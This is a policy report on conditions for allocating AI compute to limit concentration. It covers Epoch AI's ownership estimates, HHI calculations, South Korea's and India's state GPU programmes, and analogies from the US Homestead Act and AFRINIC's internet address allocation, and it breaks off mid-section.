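# Allocation rules for AI compute that limit concentration among a few holders

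## AI compute, who holds it, and how concentration is measured

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A government or other body that grants compute can attach conditions to the grant, as states have long done with land, water, radio spectrum and fishing quota. Each grant is an allocation, which gives a right to a stated amount of compute, or of use of an AI model, for a stated time. The holder of an allocation is whoever controls it, even if it is in someone else's name. These conditions matter for concentration because a handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips and demand for the chips exceeded supply in 2026.

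There are six main kinds of condition, and national compute programmes already use some of them:

- Eligibility rules decide who may receive an allocation at all.
- A cap is an upper limit on what one holder may have.
- A use requirement obliges the holder to put the allocation to a stated use, or to keep it busy to a stated degree, as some cloud providers' rules on idle chips do.
- Forfeiture is the loss of all or part of an allocation because the holder did not meet a condition.
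- A transfer limit restricts selling, leasing, lending or pooling an allocation.
- A holding charge is a recurring payment for keeping an allocation, whether or not the holder uses it.

### What the chips do, and three ways to have them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running or training it mostly involves multiplying and adding them. AI chips do huge numbers of these calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers use the chips for research, for training models, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

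A company can benefit from these chips in three ways, which give it very different amounts of control. An owner buys the chips and decides who runs what on them. A renter pays a cloud company to use a number of chips for a number of hours, and can train its own model on them or run any other program the contract allows until the contract ends. A third kind of customer pays for access to a model that someone else runs, typically by the token (a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long), and has no say over the chips.

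Giving a recipient access to a model is a way to allocate capability, and it may well be more useful than giving compute if the recipient has no engineers. But the recipient cannot use that access to train a model from scratch, and the provider can change the terms. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the Indian payments company Juspay, complained that allowances in subscription plans had fallen to a fifth of their peak, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). Juspay now does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with freely available models on GPUs it controls. Even a model's developer can lack control over the chips that run it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that when a cloud company serves an OpenAI or Anthropic model through its own platform, the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research.

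### Ownership and use

The fullest public estimates of who holds AI compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

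These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, which express a mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

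No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and companies' own disclosures. It relies heavily on Nvidia's disclosure that its five largest cloud customers account for a little over half of its data-centre revenue. The five companies' share of all compute is higher than that, largely because Google and Amazon also design their own chips, all of which Epoch AI attributes to them. Google's TPUs make up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

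Evidence is mixed on whether the rise from 63% to 71% continued into 2026. Nvidia reported that customers outside the five led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the research listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Some of those chips may go to outside buyers, since Broadcom had planned to sell TPUs to Anthropic and others.

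The distribution of compute looks different when measured by who uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates compute use by five leading developers as of December 2025, covering research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
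| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI compute in operation at that date at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. The five developers' share is then about 38%. If the lag is two quarters, the total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

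Two things explain most of the gap between 71% and 38%. First, OpenAI and Anthropic rank first and third as users but own very little of the hardware they use. Second, Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers, and Meta runs large recommender systems for advertisements and content. The two percentages are also based on different totals, chips sold for ownership and chips in operation for use. The five developers are not necessarily the five largest users of compute overall, since Meta's recommender systems alone may well use more than SpaceXAI does.

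The company that owns a data centre may not be the one that uses its compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. SpaceX kept ownership, but use of the cluster passed to a rival AI developer. A cap on use would cover such a deal, which a cap on ownership would not, but it would still leave cloud companies free to choose whom they supply.

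Use of compute may also concentrate faster than ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operational compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. If both companies' compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a joint share of 20% would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the growth rates are based on only a couple of years of data.

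### The top-five share and the HHI

The top-five share is the sum of the shares of the five largest holders. If five of ten holders have 14% each and the other five have 6% each, the top-five share is 5 × 14% = 70%. If one holder has 46% and the other nine have 6% each, the top-five share is still 46% + 4 × 6% = 70%, although a single holder now has nearly half of the total.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates the two cases. It is the sum of the squared shares of all holders:

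HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result ranges from near 0, for many small holders, to 1, for a single holder. (Competition authorities usually square percentages, which gives a scale up to 10,000.) The first group has an HHI of 5 × 0.14² + 5 × 0.06² = 0.116. The second has an HHI of 0.46² + 9 × 0.06² = 0.244, more than twice as high. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same HHI, which is between eight and nine for the first group and about four for the second.

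Epoch AI estimates that the top five owners hold 71% of AI compute. It doesn't publish an HHI, but its estimates allow a rough calculation. If Google holds 25%, Meta holds 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the other 36 points, with none larger than Google, the five contribute about 0.12 to 0.14 to the index. If no other owner holds more than 5%, the rest add at most 0.015. World ownership of AI compute therefore has an HHI of very roughly 0.12 to 0.16, about what six to eight equal owners would produce.

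Both measures depend on who counts as one holder. If the holder with 46% in the second group splits its allocation among ten affiliates with 4.6% each, the HHI drops from 0.244 to 0.054 and the top-five share from 70% to 30%, even though the same people control the same chips. Both measures therefore need a test of common control, which treats recipients controlled by the same people as one holder.

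Measures of concentration also depend on the unit. The H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, but real workloads also depend on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two holders with equal H100-equivalents may therefore have quite different capacities for the work they want to do, yet a cap set in that unit would limit them equally.

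### The shortage of 2026

*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Epoch AI researchers had found demand for tokens growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% between the start of the year and May. Later that year, a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, cited figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in twelve months.

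Higher prices hurt every buyer, but contract terms put small buyers at a particular disadvantage. Amazon's cloud customers could once rent a cluster without a multiyear commitment. As the leading AI developers took up capacity, cloud providers began to require multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost upfront and sometimes a guarantor. In India, the cloud provider Neysa told Mint (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze as falling token costs fail to*) that most of its clients had wanted contracts of six to twelve months two years earlier, but that customers were now signing for at least three years.

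A long minimum term works like a large minimum order. In 2025 a startup backed by the startup funder Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract. A three-year contract with 30% down would have required a deposit equal to 10.8 months of rent, more than five times the cost of the two months it needed. By contrast, Anthropic could commit up to $15 billion a year for its deal with SpaceX. A young company signing for three years has to guess its demand that far ahead, and many of the Indian investors in Mint's report refuse to fund such lock-ins while models change so quickly.

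Some small buyers get around barriers to access with help from their investors. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own startups in July 2026, and other venture-capital firms reserve chips and rent them out, or guarantee their companies' contracts. This help depends on having the right backer. Money alone is not always enough to get GPUs quickly. Juspay could pay for more but was still waiting three to six months for delivery.

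Some of the scarcity may come from holders booking capacity they do not need. The Journal reported that some companies sign for more than they need as a hedge, and in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers. These reports are anecdotal and give no volumes, but they describe the behaviour that use requirements exist to prevent. The shortage may also pass. In Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, two investors said they had turned down compute-trading deals partly because they doubted it would last. If chips became easy to rent, losing an allocation would be a much weaker threat.

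### How compute differs from land

Land is the oldest model for conditions of this kind, but compute differs from it in ways that matter for their design. Chips age within years and are usually assumed to have a useful life of six. An older estimate by Epoch AI found that, at the pace of growth it observed, older generations of Nvidia chips fell below half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. The 2026 shortage has slowed the loss of value. Even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relays an analysis by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's crypto arm led the first funding round of Ornn, the compute broker that supplied the prices. Still, unlike land leased for ten years, specific chips granted for ten years would probably lose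 most of their value before the term ended.

Capacity can also be used from anywhere with a network connection, so a holder that has reached its cap in one country can rent more in another. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but its users can be elsewhere.

The largest difference is that the supply of compute is growing, while the supply of land is close to fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, and growth may be slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

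At such growth rates, a rule that governs only existing chips soon covers a minority of all compute. Suppose a regulator divided all of today's AI compute equally among a hundred small holders but left new chips unregulated. If the total stock then grew 2.5-fold a year, the redistributed compute would be 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. If five companies bought 71% of the new chips, they would hold about 43% of all compute after one year and 60% after two. A rule that governed only new chips would cover 84% of the stock after two years without taking any compute from current owners.

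## How governments attach conditions to AI compute

South Korea's government pays for AI chips and assigns them to users, so it can set conditions before anyone has a claim on them. A 2025 supplementary budget covered 10,104 chips (7,848 Nvidia B200s and 2,256 older H200s), according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened its first call for applications that December, for about 4,300 chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. Since April 2026, smaller organisations have been able to apply at any time for chips that become idle.

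The guide for applicants, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서* (2026), sets out the rules of this rolling call. The call combines an eligibility rule, a cap, a use requirement, forfeiture, a ban on transfers and a monthly charge, so readers can also see how these conditions affect one another.

### The Korean rules

Only small and medium-sized companies, universities and research institutes can apply. Private hospitals and laboratories count as companies if they are small enough. Companies can't apply if they are bankrupt, are behind on their taxes or have lost all their capital. The capital test would exclude many start-ups that rely on investors' money, so applicants may count some convertible loans and preference shares as capital.

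A project gets 16 to 128 B200s or 16 to 256 H200s, in servers of eight, and can't request both types. The programme may substitute two B200 servers for four H200 servers because it considers their computing power about equal, so the cap is roughly a limit on computing power. Because of the minimum, a laboratory whose experiment needs four chips has to take 16 or go without. If it takes 16, most of them may stand idle.

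The cap of 128 B200s applies to each project rather than each holder. A company can submit one project per AI product or service, a university one per laboratory, and a research institute one per department. A company can have several projects only if their staff and tasks are clearly separate, but with three such projects it could hold 384 B200s (3 × 128) within the rules. A test of common control would count all 384 against the company.

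A rule against double support bars recipients from also having chips from another state GPU scheme, or running a publicly funded project whose budget already includes GPU costs. Applicants declare their own compliance on a checklist and in a signed pledge. The rule applies to support in place on the day the recipient signs its agreement, so it doesn't seem to cover support that begins a month later.

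Experts score each project out of 100, with up to 40 points for its technical and social effects, 30 for its contribution to the Korean AI ecosystem (including how openly the team will release its results) and 30 for the team's ability to carry it out. Projects with at least 70 points receive chips in order of score. A company gets one bonus point if its head office and all its sites are outside Seoul, Incheon and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi.

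One bonus point can decide a close ranking but will rarely do more. A separate Korean research programme sets aside 30% of its resources for researchers who are 39 or younger or within seven years of their appointment, according to Digital Today. A reserved share is a stronger measure because it guarantees a group some compute whatever its scores.

Companies pay 800,000 won a month for each B200 chip, or half that if a head of the company is 39 or younger. They pay in advance, based on the number of servers assigned rather than the hours used. At the full rate, 128 chips cost 102.4 million won a month.

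Companies in the open call pay about 12% of the rental price for their chips. This is based on a ministry official's estimate for another state project, which put six months' rent on about 1,000 GPUs at roughly 40 billion won, or 6.7 million won per chip per month (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). Even if a company could rent chips by the hour at the full rate, keeping its subsidised chips would be cheaper as long as they were busy more than 12% of the time. A charge this low helps small companies get chips, but gives them little reason to hand back those they barely use.

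The terms vary by batch of chips. In October 2026 the government offered 480 of Nvidia's newer B300s free in a 43-day trial, with 8 to 32 chips per project (최, 2026, *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원⋯NIPA "내년 정식 사업 추진*). With a maximum of 32, at least 15 projects are needed to use the whole batch, whereas four would be enough if the maximum were 128.

Allocations under the rolling call last at least a month and end by 31 December 2026. During that time the chips stay reserved for the recipient, who may use them for research, testing and training models, but not to run a commercial service. A start-up can therefore train a model on state chips but needs other chips to serve its customers.

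A recipient whose use falls short of its plan first gets a warning and then loses chips. The guide sets no numerical threshold for the shortfall. Recipients also submit a progress report halfway through the term, and the programme can end the agreement if the project is doing very badly. A good final evaluation may help a recipient's next application, and a poor one can lead to sanctions.

Some uses count as abuse regardless of utilisation. Recipients may not use the chips to mine cryptocurrency or do work for outside clients, and may not transfer, sublet, resell or share them outside the terms of their project plan. Penalties include immediate suspension, loss of the prepaid charge and exclusion from later rounds.

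The same list bans programs that only raise measured utilisation, and names GPU Burn as an example. Engineers use GPU Burn to stress-test chips by running them at full load on calculations whose results nobody needs. A recipient who fears losing its chips has a reason to run such a program, and doing so costs nothing extra because the monthly charge doesn't depend on use. But the ban covers only programs unrelated to AI training or inference. A team that retrains a model for no good reason is running a real training job, so an inspector would have to judge whether the project needed it, which is a separate problem from detecting false utilisation.

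### Who is offered idle chips first

The programme offers idle chips first to recipients that already use theirs heavily. At the midterm check, it ranks recipients whose utilisation was at least 70% in the previous month by the sum of their chips' utilisation. After an expert review, it asks the highest-ranked recipients whether they want more chips.

A project's place in the ranking is thus based on the number of chips it holds times their average utilisation. Compare a company that has 128 chips at 71% with a laboratory that has 16 chips at 100%:

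Company: 128 × 0.71 = 90.9

Laboratory: 16 × 1.00 = 16

The company ranks first by a wide margin, although it has spare capacity equal to 37 idle chips and the laboratory has none. A laboratory with 16 chips ranks below every qualifying project with 24 or more, since 24 × 0.7 = 16.8. Receiving more chips can also increase the company's advantage. If it receives 32 more and keeps them equally busy, its total rises to 113.6 in the next round. The guide sets no separate limit on these extra chips.

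The 70% threshold already screens out teams that can't use the chips they have. Ranking the remaining projects by utilisation rate, or starting with the smallest allocations, would therefore avoid waste just as well as favouring heavy users. There is still a case for favouring them, because a team that keeps 90 chips' worth of capacity busy has shown that it has the work and the engineers for it, while chips given to a team without either would sit idle. The experts could correct for the preference for size in their review, but the rules don't require them to.

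Figures from September 2026 suggest that few small recipients will reach the threshold in any case. They came out during a parliamentary audit of NIPA, the agency responsible for the programme, and cover national projects as well as the open call. ServerNews' *Южная Корея раздала более 10 000 ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) gives the share of chips in use by type of holder:

| Type of holder | Chips in use |
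|---|---|
| Large companies | 80.6% |
| Research institutes | 61.2% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 56.5% |
| Start-ups | 46.1% |
| Universities | 42.1% |
| All holders | 51.8% |

Large companies can't enter the open call, so their chips must have come through other state projects. If the government applied the open call's ranking to all its chips, large companies would probably get priority for idle ones.

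Start-ups and universities can have low use even when they need the chips they asked for, because research tends to come in bursts. A team prepares data, trains for two weeks, then spends a month working out what went wrong, and its fixed block of chips sits idle when it isn't training. The minimum of 16 chips probably makes this worse. Still, at least 15 projects were using less than 20% of their chips, which is hard to excuse.

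NIPA had not taken back any chips by then, although its rules allow it to. It has since said it will review the recipients' explanations and consider recovering chips. GPUs were also underused in another state programme, for high-performance computing, where 70% of those assigned ran at under 50% utilisation, according to *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026).

Meanwhile, small research teams and start-ups were complaining that they couldn't get enough compute, according to ServerNews. The 4,870 chips unused in September could have supplied 304 new projects of the minimum size.

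### Grants of hours instead of chips

Part of Korea's problem comes from reserving particular chips for each recipient. Research supercomputers usually give each project a budget of GPU-hours instead. Projects submit jobs to a shared queue, so when one has nothing to run, the chips can run another project's jobs. A project can still fail to spend its budget, and many centres withdraw unused time on a schedule.

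Public AI programmes in Europe and the United States grew out of this tradition. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, opened its AI Factories to companies in 2025 with three sizes of grant: up to 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for more experienced users, and more than that for large projects, which go through a fuller review. The same year, the UK's AI Research Resource offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months through an entry route. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) was open to researchers and educators at American institutions, but accepted start-ups and small companies only if they had federal grants. These terms may have changed since.

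Korea's allocations are large by comparison. The smallest reserves 16 chips, or about 11,700 GPU-hours a month, and so exceeds the UK's entry limit within a month. The largest reserves 128 chips, or about 93,000 GPU-hours a month, well above the European limit for experienced users. Large blocks suit a company that trains its own models, but a laboratory that runs occasional experiments could often manage with a small budget of hours, leaving more for others.

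### A contest that narrows the field

The Korean government has set out to concentrate chips for its most ambitious AI project. In August 2025 it chose five teams to develop Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. According to 서울신문's *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토* (2026), the contest was meant to direct GPUs to fewer and fewer companies until two remained.

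The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry then held an extra selection round, and the start-up Motif Technologies filled a vacant place. The second evaluation, in August, eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, 2026).

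If all teams in a round receive the same number of chips, the HHI within the contest depends only on the number of teams. It is 0.20 for five teams, 0.25 for four, 0.33 for three and 0.50 for two.

Each surviving team was to receive about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half, according to 경향신문's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. If the earlier figure was also per team, the total would have barely changed, from about 3,070 chips across four teams to about 3,000 across three. The survivors' extra chips would roughly equal Motif's former share.

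The contest's allocation of 1,000 B200s is almost eight times the open call's maximum of 128 per project. A project to provide AI services for the general public also exceeded that maximum, receiving 512 B200s, according to 구 in *‘모두의 AI 프로젝트’에 정부 보유 GPU 512장 투입…‘SMR·국방반도체’ 생태계 구축도 속도*. The cap spreads chips among small applicants but does not limit how much compute the government may give to projects it considers national priorities.

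How judges score a contest like this also affects which companies get the chips. Motif's model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used comparison of AI models. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and expert and user evaluations for the other 60. The ministry said Motif had scored somewhat lower on usability. It credited SK Telecom with strong usability through large commercial deployments, which a big telecoms company can arrange more easily than a start-up. The scoring may therefore have favoured larger companies, but the gap between first and last place was no more than five points in any category, and another start-up, Upstage, got through.

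In *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까*, 조 and 민 (2026) describe how companies that lost out on chips also faced falling share prices, and how technically strong companies were stigmatized. They recount the disputes that followed each round, over Naver's use of a Chinese model, the unplanned second chance that let Motif in, and Motif's elimination.

By the autumn the Korean government was rethinking the contest. It complained mainly that the process had been too slow and had spread the chips too thinly early on. Officials had seen what the newest American models could do, including Anthropic's Mythos, and concluded that catching up would take far more compute in one place.

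The ministry's budget proposal for 2027 therefore includes 4.7 trillion won for a separate project to build a frontier model, one on par with the world's best. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026). The government had already bought or ordered about 29,000 GPUs. The frontier project would have about a quarter of all state-backed chips, and a larger share of the computing power because the new chips are faster.

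One option under discussion is a joint company in which several developers work on the same model. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, said in August that there was a shared wish to stop picking a small number of winners. A joint company would do that in a sense, because the losers of the contest could take part, but it would also put all 10,000 chips under a single holder. Who controls the company would determine whether it reduces concentration or increases it. People in the industry worry that large firms with capital and infrastructure would run it and start-ups would have little say.

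The ministry plans to choose the contest's final two in mid-February 2027, and that date still stood in November, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. The finalists will be the first to be invited to join the frontier project, so success in the competition for 1,000 chips will improve a company's chances of getting access to 10,000.

Teams have had to prepare for the last round without knowing exactly what they would win. 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* recounts that officials first said support for the finalists might change, then said the planned GPUs would still come. A start-up in one of the teams complained that companies carry all the risk when policy shifts. Changing conditions partway through does the most harm to companies without the money to absorb a year spent on the wrong plan.

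### India's unassigned chips

India's government relies on private suppliers. Under its IndiaAI Mission, cloud companies commit chips to a common pool, and the government subsidises the users it approves. Most of the early capacity went to a single user. The model developer Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 of the first 4,423 chips. If that count is right, its share was 92.6%, and the HHI was at least:

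(4,096 / 4,423)² = 0.858

Even if one other company had held all the remaining 327 chips, the HHI would have been no higher than 0.863. That is close to the value of 1 for a single holder, and several times the 0.12 to 0.16 estimated for world ownership of AI compute. A new programme may look concentrated simply because its first big grant came early. Training a large model also takes thousands of chips working together, so any programme meant to produce a national model will have at least one very large recipient.

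In return, the government may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At the $1.5 billion valuation in that report, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Taxpayers would gain if Sarvam succeeds, but the government would also have a financial interest in a company whose rivals apply to the government for chips.

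According to a later count, providers had committed 33,099 chips to IndiaAI, which had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. These are press figures, not official statistics. They come from veda.ng, which took them from an Economic Times report citing a letter from IndiaAI to its providers. They are consistent with a March 2026 summary, TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), which put use at about a fifth of the available chips.

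India's 22% use rate counts unassigned chips, while Korea's 52% is a share of assigned chips only. On Korea's basis, India's rate is 59% (7,418 of 12,638), slightly better than Korea's. Most of India's idle chips, 20,461 of them, had not been assigned to any user. A strict use requirement could have freed at most the 5,220 chips that were assigned but not running. TelecomLive blames the low use on slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money, and threatening recipients with forfeiture would fix none of these.

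Cost is probably a bigger obstacle in India than in Korea. India's subsidy covers up to 40% of the cost, according to a government memo quoted in Mint's *After startups, Centre to subsidize AI chips for government bodies*, so users who receive it still pay at least 60%. Companies in Korea's open call pay about 12% of the estimated rental price. Indian officials have advertised compute at ₹65 an hour, but that price applies to entry-level chips, according to veda.ng. An H100 cost ₹134 an hour on a one-month contract in the May 2025 tender.

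The letter's figures don't list who held the assigned chips, so they give only a lower bound on concentration. If Sarvam still had its 4,096 chips, it held 32% of those assigned, and the HHI was at least 0.105. If all of its chips were also running, it accounted for 55% of those in use, and the HHI for use was at least 0.305. Slow allocation to others can therefore leave compute highly concentrated in practice, even when the programme has plenty of chips for them.

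The pool had grown to more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by August the government had approved 9.318 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects. That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to run 54 GPUs continuously for a month.

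The total is small relative to the pool. All 45,000 GPUs running around the clock would use up 9.318 million GPU-hours in less than nine days, and a single company with 4,096 chips would do so in about three months. The official total may leave out some of the compute for the 20 foundation-model proposals that the government also supports, so it can't be treated as a figure for the whole programme. But it suggests that a programme can have hundreds of recipients and still give most of them little compute.

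In June 2026 India's electronics ministry asked other ministries to estimate how many GPUs they and their research bodies would need, aiming to give them subsidised access on a larger scale. This could bring idle chips into use, but it also makes large public bodies compete with start-ups for the same subsidy.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the companies that had won bids to supply IndiaAI were likely to sell compute to customers abroad. That makes commercial sense for a provider with thousands of chips and no approved users, because it would put idle chips to use. But the chips would go to customers who could pay the market price, which would not help the Indian start-ups and laboratories that need a subsidy to get compute.

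## Residency and location requirements

A residency requirement makes an allocation conditional on the holder living or operating in a particular place. If IndiaAI's suppliers sell spare compute abroad, the chips stay in India but the customers are elsewhere, so a programme meant to help local users has to specify what must be local. Residency requirements were simpler for land, because the holder was usually a person and the land could not move.

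A residency rule works against concentration in two ways when the holder is a person. Someone who wants to farm a plot can easily live on it, but an investor in a distant city would have to give up a home and an income to do so. A person can also live in only one place at a time, so nobody can personally satisfy the rule on more than one plot.

### The Homestead Act

The US Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers up to 160 acres (65 hectares) of public land almost free of charge. Native Americans had lost much of this land. Congress set the limit to stop speculators and monopolists from amassing large holdings, according to Milestone Documents, a collection of annotated historical texts.

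Getting the land took four steps:

1. The claimant went to the land office, paid $10 and swore to be the head of a family, at least 21 years old or a military veteran. The claimant also swore never to have fought against the United States.
2. The claimant lived on the land and farmed it for five years. The government could take it back if the claimant moved away or abandoned it for more than six months.
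3. Within the next two years, the claimant brought two credible witnesses to confirm the five years, and swore not to have sold any of the land.
4. The government issued a patent, the document that transferred ownership.

To exclude front holders, the first step required claimants to swear that the land was for their own exclusive benefit, and not "directly or indirectly for the use or benefit of any other person" (National Archives copy). The restrictions ended once a settler had completed the five years and received the patent. The settler could then sell to anyone, including large landowners.

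The Act also let claimants buy their land early, which was known as commutation. A claimant who could show about six months of settlement and cultivation could pay the government's minimum price, usually $1.25 an acre, and get title at once. Congress raised the requirement to fourteen months in 1891. Before then, a claimant could get title to a full claim for $200 in a tenth of the usual time.

Commutation helped honest settlers who needed title to borrow against their land, but it also made front holders much cheaper. Timber, mining and cattle companies paid people to file claims, stay for the minimum period (or pretend to) and then hand over the title. A company that wanted 16,000 acres needed 100 claimants and $20,000 for the government, plus whatever it paid the claimants. This made sense for the company whenever:

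value of the land > claimant's fee + purchase price + expected cost of getting caught

The fee was high under a five-year residency requirement, because few people would give up five years of their lives for a small sum, and low under a six-month requirement.

Companies that hired people to claim land ran the risk that the claimants would keep it. In *Anderson v. Carkins* (1890), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce a homesteader's promise to hand over land after getting title to it, so a company could not sue for land it had paid a claimant to obtain.

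The Timber Culture Act of 1873 offered land to people who planted trees on it. It had no residency requirement, and a settler could add such a claim to an existing homestead, according to *Homestead Acts*. One person could therefore hold two claims while living on only one.

### Estimates of homestead fraud

Many historians, including Fred Shannon, came to see homestead fraud as widespread. *Revisiting an Origin Story* (Cleveland Review of Books, 2019) summarises their case that too few homesteaders completed their claims and that the process was deeply corrupt.

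Richard Edwards, Jacob Friefeld and Rebecca Wingo challenged this view in *Homesteading the Plains* (2017). They used land records from Nebraska, the first state whose homestead claims were all available digitally. They chose ten townships in Custer and Dawes Counties where settlers had acquired most of the land under the Act, and built a database of all 621 successful claims there. An extract on the blog Far Outliers (2023) lists what they recorded, including each claimant's age and origin, the acreage broken, the improvements made and any absences from the land.

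The highest estimate was that 8.5% of the homestead claims studied, or about 53, may have been fraudulent. Far Outliers' extract *Calculating Homestead Fraud Rates* (2023) reports other plausible estimates of about half that rate.

Since the database covers every successful claim in the ten townships, the main uncertainty is how typical those townships were. They were farming districts where homesteading was the usual route to ownership, and the claims date from the last decades of the nineteenth century. Fraud may well have been more common in forests, where companies wanted the timber and few people wanted to farm. The database also omits uncompleted claims, including those of speculators who held land for a while and then took money to give it up to someone else.

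Edwards and his co-authors give neighbours much of the credit for deterring fraud. Earlier historians had assumed that enforcement was weak because a few overworked clerks ran the land offices. But settlers also policed one another's claims, according to an extract in Far Outliers' *Missouri River Travelogue*. They could see whether anyone lived in a neighbour's cabin or ploughed the field beside it. Neighbours couldn't check the use of compute this way, because people outside a data centre can't see whose work its chips are doing.

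### Africa's internet addresses

Internet addresses are closer to compute, because companies hold them and can use them almost anywhere. Each is a number that identifies a device or network online. The older type, IPv4, has about 3.7 billion addresses for general use, too few for today's internet. Five regional registries distribute addresses, including AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius that serves Africa and the Indian Ocean.

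From 2015 to March 2017, AFRINIC was the only registry with a large pool of unused IPv4 addresses. Members paid small administrative fees for them, while the market price was about $8 per address in 2017 and $30 by 2021, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers. Anyone able to qualify as African could therefore get addresses for far less than their market value.

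Lu Heng, a Chinese entrepreneur, registered his company Cloud Innovation in the Seychelles, which is in AFRINIC's region. AFRINIC granted it 6,291,456 IP addresses in four blocks, the first in July 2013 and the others over the next three years, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. At $30 each, they would have been worth about $189 million in 2021.

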